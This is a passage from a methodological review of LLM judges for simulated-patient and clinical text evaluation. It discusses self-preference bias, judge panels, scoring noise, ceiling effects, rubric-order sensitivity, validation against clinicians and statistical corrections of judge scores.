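Random errors can therefore still affect the bias measure, but mainly for weak models. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answer 4.5th on average. The other judges placed Qwen 3.8 27B's answers seventh, so random ranking would give it a bias of +2.5 without any favouritism. Its actual bias of 0.32 could arise if it ranked at random only about one time in eight and otherwise agreed with the other judges. For a strong model, random errors lower the measured bias, because they move its good answers down towards the middle of the ranking. Random errors could explain the whole effect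 for the two Qwen judges, but not for Opus, Terra or Gemini 3.7 Flash, and they could account for at most about 0.2 of Sol's 2.94.

Ranking also slightly inflates the measure, because when the other judges move their own answers up, they push everyone else's down. If all eight judges were equally biased, this would account for an eighth of the 1.22 places.

A harder problem is that a judge's preference for a certain style can look like self-preference, as in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. The planned comparison with physicians was incomplete, so the preference for that style may even be justified. The design accounts for differences in quality and most random error, but it can't distinguish a judge's preference for its own text from a preference for style or from shared mistakes.

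### Therapy dialogues whose winner depended on the judge

*Roleplaying with Structure* (Vu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents SQPsychConv, a collection of synthetic therapy sessions based on questionnaire answers and background facts for 2,090 anonymous people in Germany, some with major depression and some without. Seven open models each generated a session for every person, with one copy of the model playing the therapist and another the client.

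Four judge models scored the therapist out of 18 and the client out of 8. Two psychotherapists used the same form to score a small sample.

| Rater | Best therapist | Best client |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemma | Command |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Nemotron | Nemotron |
| GPT-4o | Command | Command |
| GPT-4o mini | Command | Command |
| Two psychotherapists | Gemma | Llama 3.3 |

Gemini ranked Gemma's therapist first, which may reflect a preference for another Google model, but the evidence is weak. Gemma's lead was 0.1 points out of 18, the psychotherapists also ranked its therapist first, and Gemini ranked Gemma's clients only third. GPT-4o scored an older collection of its own sessions below those of four of the seven open models. None of the seven came from OpenAI or DeepSeek, so the study can't show how the other three judges would score new sessions from a model by their own developer.

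In the client scores, the judges' disagreement with the psychotherapists is a bigger problem than any preference for their own model family. The psychotherapists gave Llama's clients the highest average, 7.2, and Command's the lowest, 5.6, but all four judges ranked Llama's clients last or second to last. Concise speech earns points on the form, and Llama's clients averaged 17 tokens per turn against 57 for Command's, so the psychotherapists' ranking is easier to defend. The psychotherapists read only five sessions per model and agreed only moderately with each other (ICC 0.45), and the judges' averages come from a different sample. Still, the gap between Llama and Command is large compared with the spread of the psychotherapists' marks.

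### Where one family can recur in a patient simulation

In a simulated-patient evaluation, models from the same family may write the patient's profile, play the patient, and judge the conversation. Each pairing of these roles could distort the scores differently.

| Related models | Possible effect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and judge | The judge overrates the patient's answers | Gemini ranked Gemma's clients third of seven |
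| Profile writer and judge | The judge favours phrases that the patient took from the profile | Neither the medical nor the counselling study tested this |
| Profile writer and patient | The patient follows a profile in familiar wording more easily | Neither study tested this |

The medical study gives much better evidence about a fourth pairing, the doctor and the judge. Its patient was always Mistral. No model wrote a profile in either the medical study or the one by Vu and colleagues, because the first took its cases from teaching materials and the second used fixed descriptions to convert questionnaires into text. DEPROFILE paired a GPT-5 judge with GPT-4o-mini patients, but it had no second judge for comparison, so its scores can't show whether GPT-5 favoured them.

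Self-preference in the doctor's scores may not carry over to the patient's. A judge rating a doctor can reward the medical reasoning it would have used, whereas a patient mostly recounts a profile that the judge can check. Realism is more subjective than symptom consistency, so a judge would probably favour a patient played by a related model more when scoring realism than when scoring symptom consistency.

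A team can test for self-preference without clinicians by simulating patients with two models from different families and using one judge from each family. For example, both judges could score the same dialogues for realism.

| | Patient from family A | Patient from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Judge from family B | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The judges differ in overall strictness, and one patient may really be better, but neither affects the difference between the rows. Judge A scores its relative 0.4 points higher than the other patient, and judge B scores the two equally. Together, the judges therefore favour their relatives by 0.4 points. The table can't show whether A overrates its own patient or B underrates a better one, but expert scores would.

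The medical study also suggests that using a sister model from the same family as the judge wouldn't reduce the bias much. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other families' judges did. Ansari and colleagues say they can't separate this family preference from a judge's preference for its own answers. But if the 1.27 average gives both judges in a family equal weight, the published figures imply a bias of about 1.4 places towards a model's own answers and 1.2 towards its sister's.

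### Panels of judges from different families

The usual remedy is a panel of judges from different model families. If a team averages five judges' scores and one judge adds half a point to models from its own family, their average score rises by only 0.1. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of judges from five families reduced GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench from 20 to 4.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, the reductions were small and none was statistically clear.

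Pombal and colleagues' analysis doesn't support their claim that the improvement came mainly from accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, from the variety of families. It relates the make-up of 2,497 possible panels to the average self-preference of their members when each judges alone, so it doesn't measure the effect of voting. This average was higher in panels with more accurate members. It was also slightly higher in panels with more families on IFEval, with no clear difference on LiveCodeBench.

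*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the choice of families changes results. Judges from four open model families compared pairs of answers to 194 general prompts, and no judge evaluated its own answers. Each family's answers received more support from the related judge than from the other three, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma). Qwen's answers, for example, received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Comparing how one judge treats different families would have been misleading. Qwen would have looked the most biased because it wrote the best answers, and Yi would have looked fair because it wrote the worst.

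Replacing a balanced panel of all four families with a panel that had one judge related to one of the candidates changed 18.5% of the outcomes. Favouritism doesn't explain all of these changes, since removing one family from the balanced panel changed up to 13.4%. Awuni and colleagues recommend that no candidate's family dominate the panel and that researchers report how the results change with the panel's members.

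For simulated patients, the balance of a judge panel depends on which backbones the team compares. A panel with a GPT judge but no Llama judge still gives a GPT patient a small advantage over a Llama patient. A panel with one judge from each backbone's family gives every patient one judge that favours it, though the strength of that preference varies between judges. Choosing judges from families that supply none of the patients is cleaner, just as Ansari and colleagues chose a patient from a family that supplied none of the judges.

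Neither arrangement corrects a preference that the judges share. The five judges in Pombal and colleagues' panel agreed with one another more than chance would produce on the IFEval criteria that every model had failed, so they made some of the same mistakes. Averaging the four judges' client scores for SQPsychConv puts Command first, although the psychotherapists rated its clients lowest.

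## Repeatability, score ceilings and sensitivity to wording

LLM judges also make errors unrelated to who wrote the text. The same dialogue can get a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next, and reordering the lines of the rubric can change the score.

### The same judge, asked fifty times

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge two good answers to each of 29 general questions. At a temperature of 1, each judge compared every pair 50 times and scored every answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10.

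The flip rate is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.6% but varied widely between questions. The verdict never changed for at least 11 of the 29 questions, while the flip rate was above 20% for eight. The highest was 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

With repeated runs treated as raters, the 1-to-10 scores had an ICC(2,1) of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single score could easily be a point too high or too low. The ICCs are low partly because the answers were so similar, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Across both judges, about 55% of the variance in scores came from differences between questions, and the rest was noise between runs.

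The average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 0.36 when GPT-4.1-mini was, yet in pairwise comparison the same judges often picked a clear winner. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise comparison exaggerates differences that barely exist. But the differences may have been real and hidden by the scale, since two answers that both score 9 have little room to differ. The paper doesn't settle this, partly because it uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the one GPT-4o-mini wrote, so a judge that always chose A may have been responding to the order.

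Lowering the temperature to 0 cut the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small computational differences on OpenAI's servers, but the study also shuffled the answer order between runs, which alone could cause flips. Scores also vary at temperature 0. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran seven judges twice with the same prompt on five sets of general texts, and the two scores matched for 64% to 98% of the texts, depending on the judge and the material.

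Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict makes the verdict more consistent, but with diminishing returns. A single run matched the judge's own 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, the majority of three runs about 90%, of 11 runs 95% and of 20 runs 97%. On most questions, runs beyond about 20 add little. The 50-run majority can still be wrong, as it was not checked against human verdicts.

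### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose a judge scores every dialogue b points too high on average, and its scores for one dialogue vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ. If the runs are independent, the typical error of an average of n runs is

typical error = √(b² + σ²/n)

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. The table uses an invented judge on a 1-to-5 scale that is 1 point too lenient and has a σ of 0.6.

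| Runs averaged | Random error | Constant bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After 50 runs, the judge will give a score of almost exactly 4 to a dialogue that deserves a 3. Because that score is stable, it could look more trustworthy than it is.

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 LLM judges scored 2,377 school essays at least three times each. One or two runs were enough for a stable score, but on three of the four sets of English essays, the averaged scores were still less accurate than a second trained human's. On a Brazilian exam marked out of 1,000, the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average. This gap was not visible in their correlations with the human marks, which were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

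### Scores at the top of the scale

The clearest example of a ceiling effect comes from profiles of fictional police officers. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to write the profiles, which had sections on mood, thoughts, family and medical history much like those in a simulated patient's profile. People and two LLM judges then rated 55 of the profiles from 0 to 5.

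| Criterion | People | GPT judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 4.27 | 5.00 | 4.78 |
| Clarity | 4.31 | 5.00 | 4.95 |
| Psychological depth | 4.49 | 5.00 | 4.87 |
| Informativeness | 4.51 | 5.00 | 4.82 |
| Demographic fidelity | 4.65 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| Coherence | 4.67 | 5.00 | 4.91 |
| Consistency | 4.73 | 5.00 | 4.80 |
| Ethical considerations | 4.86 | 5.00 | 4.80 |
| Originality | 4.60 | 4.04 | 3.93 |
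| Diversity | 4.96 | 3.51 | 3.91 |

The GPT judge averaged exactly 5.000 on eight of the ten criteria, which means it gave all 55 profiles full marks on each. (The paper also prints 4.50 for consistency in one place, but that can't be right, because it would put the GPT judge's average 0.30 below Claude's, while the published average gap between their individual scores is only 0.20.) On those eight criteria, the GPT judge's scores can't help anyone choose between profiles, although people did see differences. Self-preference may have contributed to the high scores, but the Claude judge's scores were nearly as high.

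The judges were lenient on some criteria, but they scored originality and diversity lower than people did, perhaps because one profile gives little evidence of how varied the whole set is.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) took ten scores for each response and also found them bunched near the top of the scale, with frequent ties. GPT-5's scores for DEPROFILE's event richness were similarly bunched, averaging 4.86. G-Eval's probability weighting can break some of these ties, but not if the judge puts nearly all its probability on 5.

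### Why agreement statistics fail near a ceiling

Correlations are undefined for a judge that gives every dialogue a 5. They are hardly more useful if the judge gives one dialogue out of 55 a 4, because the correlation then depends entirely on how the experts rated that dialogue.

Cohen's κ has a different problem. If the judge gives every dialogue a 5 and the experts give a 5 to 60% of them, the observed agreement, p, is 0.60. The agreement expected by chance, c, is also 0.60, because a judge that always gives a 5 would match the experts on 60% of the dialogues regardless of their content. So κ = (0.60 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0, and it would also be 0 if the experts gave a 5 to any other share below 100%.

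A judge that gives nearly every dialogue the same score does no better. In this invented example, the judge and an expert each rate 100 dialogues using only 4s and 5s, and they agree on 90 of them both times.

| How each rater used the scale | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 fours and 50 fives | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 fours and 95 fives | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

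The second κ is correct. The raters never gave the same dialogue a 4, so there is no evidence that they recognise the same weaknesses, but they gave so few 4s that there is hardly any evidence against it.

Yost and colleagues mention this problem, yet they report κ values of 0.45 to 0.89 between people and the GPT judge on most of the criteria where that judge always gave a 5. Those values are impossible when one rater never varies, and they look more like plain percentages of matching scores. On the clarity criterion, for example, the published κ between the two judges is 0.95 and Claude's average score was 4.95. If Claude gave a 4 to one profile in twenty and a 5 to the rest, it would have that average and would match the GPT judge on 95% of profiles.

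When scores cluster, each rater's full score distribution is more informative than any single coefficient. A team can also include deliberately bad dialogues to check whether the judge ever scores in the lower half of the scale.

### The order and numbering of the rubric

A rubric with a description for each mark resembles a multiple-choice question, and language models are known to favour options in certain positions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the five descriptions so that every mark appeared equally often in every position, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite bias, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose all positions almost equally often.

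Asking the judge to ignore the rubric's order didn't help. Repeating the prompt with the same order helped little, because a fixed order acts like the constant bias b. Ten runs with the same order produced only 8% of the improvement in correlation with human ratings that ten different orders produced. Three different orders produced 70%. A team that can afford several runs should therefore shuffle the rubric between them.

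The labels on the marks matter as well. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), the researchers changed one thing at a time in a 1-to-5 prompt and counted how many scores changed. The figures for GPT-4o are:

| Change to the prompt | Scores that changed |
|---|---|
| Descriptions listed from 5 down to 1 | 20–24% |
| Letters instead of numbers | 18–20% |
| Roman numerals instead of numbers | 16–23% |
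| A model answer added and labelled 5 | 46% |

Some of these scores would have changed anyway, but the study had no repeat runs with the original prompt to show how many. A model answer gives the judge new information, so many of the changes in the last row could be improvements.

Kim and colleagues compared repeat runs of the same prompt with runs that reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent, and converted the reversed scores back. On news summaries, GPT-4o-mini gave the same score 90% of the time when the prompt stayed the same but 65% of the time when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, agreement fell only from 86% to 82%. Agreement was lower with the reversed scale in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and material, and the drop was statistically clear in 25. Some evaluations do use reversed scales, such as Rudolph and colleagues' test of a simulated counselling client, where 0 was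 the best mark.

These experiments mostly used summaries, stories and chatbot answers. None used clinical dialogue, so the size of the effect on a long patient interview is unknown.

### Several criteria in one reply

Putting all the criteria in one prompt creates a second kind of order effect. Xu and colleagues rotated the order of the criteria in prompts requiring all the scores in one reply. Six judges scored news summaries on four criteria and short stories on six, including empathy. A criterion's position significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The gap between a criterion's best and worst position averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points, depending on the judge and the texts, and reached 0.80 for one criterion.

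Earlier scores may influence later ones, since the judge has already written them when it reaches the next criterion. The experiment doesn't prove this, because it varied only the order of the criteria, not the earlier scores themselves. Sunkavalli gives more direct evidence of a halo effect, finding that scoring each quality of an essay in a separate call roughly halved the excess correlation between the scores. Trained human markers show halo effects too, and a check on the same marking scheme found no convincing evidence that the LLM judges were worse.

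*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also tried both arrangements, on material that included chatbot conversations and replies to health questions. Its main conclusions, about whether cheaper classifiers can replace LLM judges, were the same either way, but they concern accuracy and cost. A judge could match human labels equally often in both arrangements and one score could still influence another, so the study doesn't test for a halo effect.

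DEPROFILE's judge scored three criteria in one reply, in the same order for every patient. The order therefore probably affects the level of the scores more than the comparison between patients. Scoring each criterion in a separate call would remove any effect of order, but would take three times as many requests.

### An audit on clinical documents

The broadest test on clinical text is *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026). It used German documents from a university hospital, which clinical experts had already rated:

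| Material | Judge's task | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical reports | Score from 1 to 5 | 105 summaries |
| Summaries of nursing notes | Score from 1 to 5, plus two yes-or-no criteria | 97 summaries |
| Discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model | Pick the better one | 35 pairs |
| Letters explaining cancer findings to patients | Find errors | 710 sections |

Six open models served as judges, with three prompts: the criteria alone, the criteria with the detailed rules used to train the human raters, and the criteria with worked examples. A fourth setup used the majority vote of three judges.

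Pakull and colleagues then asked what would change if a judge replaced the experts, using one of the best-performing setups for each task. The judge gave a different mark from the panel in 57.2% of cases, named a different winner in 41.7% of the pairwise decisions and missed about 10% of the serious errors. The first figure may be less bad than it sounds, because individual experts also differ from their panel, but the audit gives no equivalent figure for replacing the panel with one expert. However, random disagreement would go in both directions, and the judge's mostly didn't. On the medical reports, it scored succinctness 1.31 points too high on average and thoroughness 0.48 too low.

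The detailed rules made scoring worse for every model, raising the average error by up to 0.25 points, even though detailed guidelines had greatly improved GPT-4's scores for the working alliance between counsellor and client. Pakull and colleagues suggest that the rules interfere with the meaning a model already attaches to a word such as "thorough". That fits research cited in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, in which judges often applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. Worked examples reduced the error for three models. No prompt improved any model's results on all three kinds of task, so a prompt tuned for scoring may not work for finding errors.

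Swapping the order of two discharge summaries reversed the verdict in 17% to 34% of cases, depending on the judge. Scores also varied between runs, by about 0.03 points for the steadiest models and by 0.29 for GPT-OSS-120B with the plain prompt. Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. The reasoning version of one Qwen model scored the medical reports less accurately than the ordinary version and found fewer of the serious errors in the letters (62% against 90% with the detailed rules).

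Agreement coefficients hid much of this. The audit used Gwet's AC2, which stays usable when most marks are the same, with weights that give partial credit for near misses. With these weights, two marks one point apart on a five-point scale count as 94% agreement, so a judge that is always one point too lenient can still get a high coefficient. On the medical reports, the judges' coefficients ranged from 0.62 to 0.87, conventionally described as "substantial" to "almost perfect", although every judge's average error was significantly larger than the experts'.

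The audit's letters to patients are its closest material to a simulated patient, but they only loosely resemble one. The audit also excluded commercial models such as GPT-5 because European hospitals can't easily send them patient data.

### Length and countable criteria

Pakull and colleagues interpret the inflated succinctness scores as a sign of length bias, the tendency of judges to favour longer texts. This evidence is indirect, because the judges never scored a long and a short version of the same summary. The evidence from clinical dialogue is also indirect. In the SQPsychConv therapy sessions, most judges preferred Command's wordy clients to Llama's concise ones, while the psychotherapists preferred Llama's, but the two sets of clients differed in more than length.

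Event richness scores would tend to rise with length even if the judge had no bias toward longer answers. A patient who mentions one life event every 50 words and answers ten questions in 18 words each, the average for the people in PSI-Bench, mentions about four events. At the same rate, a patient who uses 64 words per answer, as the briefest simulated patients there did, mentions about 13. The second patient will also tend to cover more kinds of event and more dates, so a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would give it a higher score, even though the first talks more like a real patient.

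Dividing the event count by the word count would correct for this, but it would reward a patient who lists events in clipped phrases. A better check is to give all the patients the same word limit or to compare dialogues of similar length. DEPROFILE's judge returned a list of the events it found, so its developers could plot event counts against word counts without scoring the dialogues again.

### New versions of the judge

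Developers often replace their models, and a new version can mark more strictly or leniently. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, including successive versions of Claude Sonnet, on the Brazilian essays. All five changes shifted the average score by more than chance would explain, and the largest shift was 133 points out of 1,000. A school that switched judges between two year groups could have seen its average fall by that much even if the pupils wrote equally well.

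The same fraction of a 1-to-5 scale is about half a point. DEPROFILE's timeline raised event richness by 0.29, so changing the judge midway through such a comparison could hide the effect or create a false one. In four of the five cases the judge's agreement with human markers also changed, so the new version's scores differed from the old one's by more than a constant.

Teams can't always keep the old version. During the study, Amazon's cloud service withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. Teams can also change judges unintentionally, for instance if they use DeepEval's default model and an update replaces it.

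Rescoring a fixed set of texts after every change is an easy safeguard. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. For simulated patients, the equivalent would be to score a few dozen stored dialogues with both versions before comparing new results with old ones.

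## Checking a judge against clinicians and correcting its scores

Rescoring stored dialogues can show that a judge's scores have shifted, but the team needs clinicians' ratings to tell whether the original scores were right. Clinicians can rate only a small share of the dialogues, so it matters which ones the team selects and how it uses the ratings.

### Steps in a validation

A team could validate a judge of simulated patients as follows:

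1. Write and revise the judge's prompt on a development set of dialogues, then stop changing it. Leave those dialogues out of the test, because the prompt has been adjusted to get them right.
2. Draw a random sample from the dialogues the judge will be used on, with enough from every system under comparison.
3. Have at least three clinicians rate the sample independently with the judge's own rubric. Hide the judge's scores and the name of the system.
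4. Measure how well the clinicians agree with one another before they discuss any dialogue.
5. Compare the judge with the clinicians separately for each criterion and each system. Report the average difference in scores as well as a correlation.

The exercise can end early, at step 4, if the clinicians can't agree on what counts as realistic. The rubric then needs work before it is worth checking whether the judge applies it properly.

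### A judge for surgical patients' questions

Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*. Their judge checks a Mayo Clinic chatbot that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. It sorts responses into four categories, based on whether the question is within the chatbot's scope and whether the chatbot handled it properly.

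The team refined the prompt on 132 questions that two physicians had made up to test difficult cases. They then ran it unchanged on 1,285 real exchanges with 112 patients. Two physicians had classified each exchange without seeing each other's answers, and they settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. The judge chose the same category as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges (κ = 0.852).

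Reducing the four categories to correct and incorrect shows what kinds of error remain:

| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 878 | 35 |
| Judge: incorrect | 50 | 322 |

The judge accepted 878 of the 928 good answers (94.6% sensitivity) and rejected 322 of the 357 bad ones (90.2% specificity). The 50 good answers it rejected were often a bit vague. For half of them, the reason it gave was that the chatbot hadn't addressed the exact point the patient had asked about.

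The judge marked the chatbot correct 71.1% of the time, and the physicians marked it correct 72.2% of the time. The two figures are so close partly because the number of wrong answers the judge accepted nearly equalled the number of correct answers it rejected, and that balance depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If a later version answered 95% of questions properly and the judge made errors at the same rates, the judge would score it at only 90%.

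The study has limits as a model for others. The 93.1% comes from comparing the judge with labels that the physicians had agreed on together, and Collaco and colleagues report the physicians' agreement with one another only in an appendix. The chatbot and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may share some mistakes. The study tested only one chatbot, so it is unknown whether the error rates would hold for another.

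### Physicians' agreement as the yardstick

In *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), eight language models each explain a hospital discharge to 320 simulated patients, and another model, Gemma 4 31B, judges the explanations. Physicians also judged explanations using the same instructions, without seeing the judge's verdicts or the name of the model that gave the explanation. *DischargeBench* reports the physicians' agreement alongside the judge's.

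| What they rated | Statistic | Physicians with each other | Judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Spearman's ρ | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Responsiveness | Spearman's ρ | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Clarity | Spearman's ρ | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Clinical relevance | Spearman's ρ | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Topics covered | Cohen's κ | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| What the patient had understood | Weighted κ | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Whether the record supports a claim | Cohen's κ | 0.67 | 0.57 |
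| Whether a claim is harmful | Weighted κ | 0.59 | 0.41 |

On clarity and clinical relevance, the physicians' agreement with each other was about zero, so the judge's higher agreement with them doesn't show that it rated well. One physician gave clarity a 5 in 42 of 45 conversations, the other tended to score a point lower, and they had only 20 conversations in common. The lower half of the table is more useful because three physicians rated every item there. On each item, the judge agreed with the physicians less than they agreed with each other, and the gap was largest for what the patient had understood. Jang and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-flash as judges of conversation quality, and neither agreed with the physicians noticeably better than Gemma did.

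The harm ratings show why the sample should be random. Because harmful claims are rare, Jang and colleagues included many claims the judge had flagged. By majority vote, the physicians confirmed 17 of the 35 claims the judge had called harmful and found 4 harmful claims among 30 it had called appropriate. The researchers conclude that the judge raises false alarms more often than it misses harm, and that their published harm rates are therefore probably too high.

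That doesn't follow, because in ordinary use the judge passes far more claims than it flags. If it flagged 100 claims out of 10,000, the rates in the sample would imply about 51 false alarms among those 100 and about 1,320 harmful claims among the 9,900 it passed. The second figure rests on only thirty claims, too few to take it literally. But the highest rate the benchmark reports for either type of harmful claim is about 2%, so even a small share of misses among the passed claims would make the published rates too low. A team that samples by the judge's verdict has to reweight the results to match the proportions of flagged and passed claims in ordinary use.

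The validation also can't show whether the judge favours one of the eight models, because the physicians rated 25 conversations for topics and understanding, about three per model.

### When can a judge stand in for a clinician?

Comparing the judge's κ of 0.60 with the physicians' 0.69 doesn't show whether the judge is good enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a yes-or-no rule for deciding this. It needs at least three human raters and, in most of their tests, 50 to 100 texts.

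The test leaves out one rater at a time. For each text, it compares how close the judge's score is to the remaining raters' scores with how close the omitted rater's score is. In an invented example, clinician A is left out and the results for 100 dialogues are:

| Closer to the other clinicians | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| The judge | 25 |
| Clinician A | 27 |
| Equally close | 48 |

Ties count for both, so the judge did at least as well as A on 73% of dialogues and A did at least as well as the judge on 75%. Because human ratings cost more, the test subtracts an allowance called ε from the human's figure. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, which lowers A's figure to 55%. The judge's 73% is significantly higher than that (p = 0.007), so the judge wins against A. The procedure repeats this for every clinician, with a correction for running several tests, and the judge passes if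 it wins against at least half of them.

A judge therefore "wins" if it is not much worse than a clinician, so it could pass while being a little worse than every clinician on the panel. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold where the stakes are high.

They tried the test with models from 2024 on ten sets of ratings. The set closest to counselling contained expert ratings of chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini passed overall on this set, but no model passed on four of its ten aspects. Those four often needed more emotional intelligence or a better grasp of context. On SummEval, the news summaries G-Eval became known for scoring, no model passed until the researchers put four worked examples in the prompt.

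When most ratings are alike, comparing a judge with an omitted rater can favor a judge that keeps giving the usual score, even if it can't tell good texts from bad. On SummEval, Mistral 7B's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ratings, yet it did at least as well as the omitted rater 62% of the time. GPT-4o did so only 48% of the time, despite a correlation of 0.54. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test for unbalanced ratings, which teams would need if nearly all their simulated patients score 4 or 5.

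*AltRA-Test* (2026) is designed for cases where clinicians are too busy to all read the same dialogues. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings per text, swaps one for the judge's, and checks whether the mixed group agrees about as well as the all-human group. About 100 texts were often enough, and language models passed in about half of the experiments on real data.

### Correcting yes-or-no verdicts

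A judge that passes one of these tests can still be too lenient on average. If the team knows how often the judge errs in each direction, it can correct for that. Suppose a judge decides whether each dialogue matches the patient's profile and passes 80% of them. On a sample that clinicians have labelled, it passes 95% of the good dialogues (its sensitivity) and fails 60% of the bad ones (its specificity). The true share of good dialogues is then

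true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 73%

As a check, if 727 of 1,000 dialogues are good, the judge passes 95% of them (691) and wrongly passes 40% of the 273 bad ones (109), for a total of 800.

The formula comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and add a confidence interval. Apart from small adjustments for sample size, the variance behind the interval is

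variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the pass rate among n dialogues, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity measured on m₁ good dialogues, and q₀ the specificity measured on m₀ bad ones. With 1,000 judged dialogues and 100 labelled ones of each kind, the 95% interval runs from 64% to 82%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from about 78% to 82%. Having the judge read more dialogues hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample.

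The 200 labels might even be more useful without the judge. If clinicians rated 200 dialogues chosen at random and found 73% of them good, the margin would be about 6 points either way, compared with 9 for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both are above about 85%, and higher still when most dialogues are good or most are bad. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

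The correction treats the clinicians' labels as correct and assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled dialogues as on the rest. The proportion of good dialogues can differ between the two sets, so a team can label extra bad ones to measure specificity properly.

### Correcting an average score

For 1-to-5 scores there is a simpler correction. The judge averages 4.6 over 1,000 dialogues. Clinicians rate a further 50, drawn at random from the same source, and average 3.3, while the judge averages 4.5 on those 50. The gap between experts and judge is 3.3 − 4.5 = −1.2, so the corrected average is

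4.6 + (3.3 − 4.5) = 3.4

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the result is right on average at any sample size, provided both sets of dialogues come from the same population.

The standard error has one part for each set:

standard error = √(variance of judge's scores / 1,000 + variance of the gap / 50)

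If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the gap between judge and clinician scores has a standard deviation of 0.8 across dialogues, the standard error is 0.115 and the 95% interval is about 3.2 to 3.6. If the clinicians' scores have a standard deviation of 1, their 50 ratings alone would give 3.3, with an interval from 3.0 to 3.6. Adding the judge's scores narrows the interval about as much as 26 more clinician ratings would.

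*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for such estimates, calls the total of 76 ratings the effective sample size. This figure is worth reporting because it shows how much the judge contributed. The library can also multiply the judge's part of the formula by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 leaves only the experts' average, which limits the damage from a poor judge. The usual interval becomes unreliable when the labelled sample is small, and resampling the data is an alternative. The team also has to fix the sample size in advance, because adding ratings until the interval looks good makes the interval invalid.

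Unrepresentative labelled dialogues distort this correction more easily than the one for yes-or-no verdicts. If half of the labelled dialogues are good, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 passes 67.5% of them, so the gap is −17.5 points. Subtracting 17.5 points from the 80% pass rate on the main set then gives 62.5% instead of 73%, although the judge behaved the same way on both sets.

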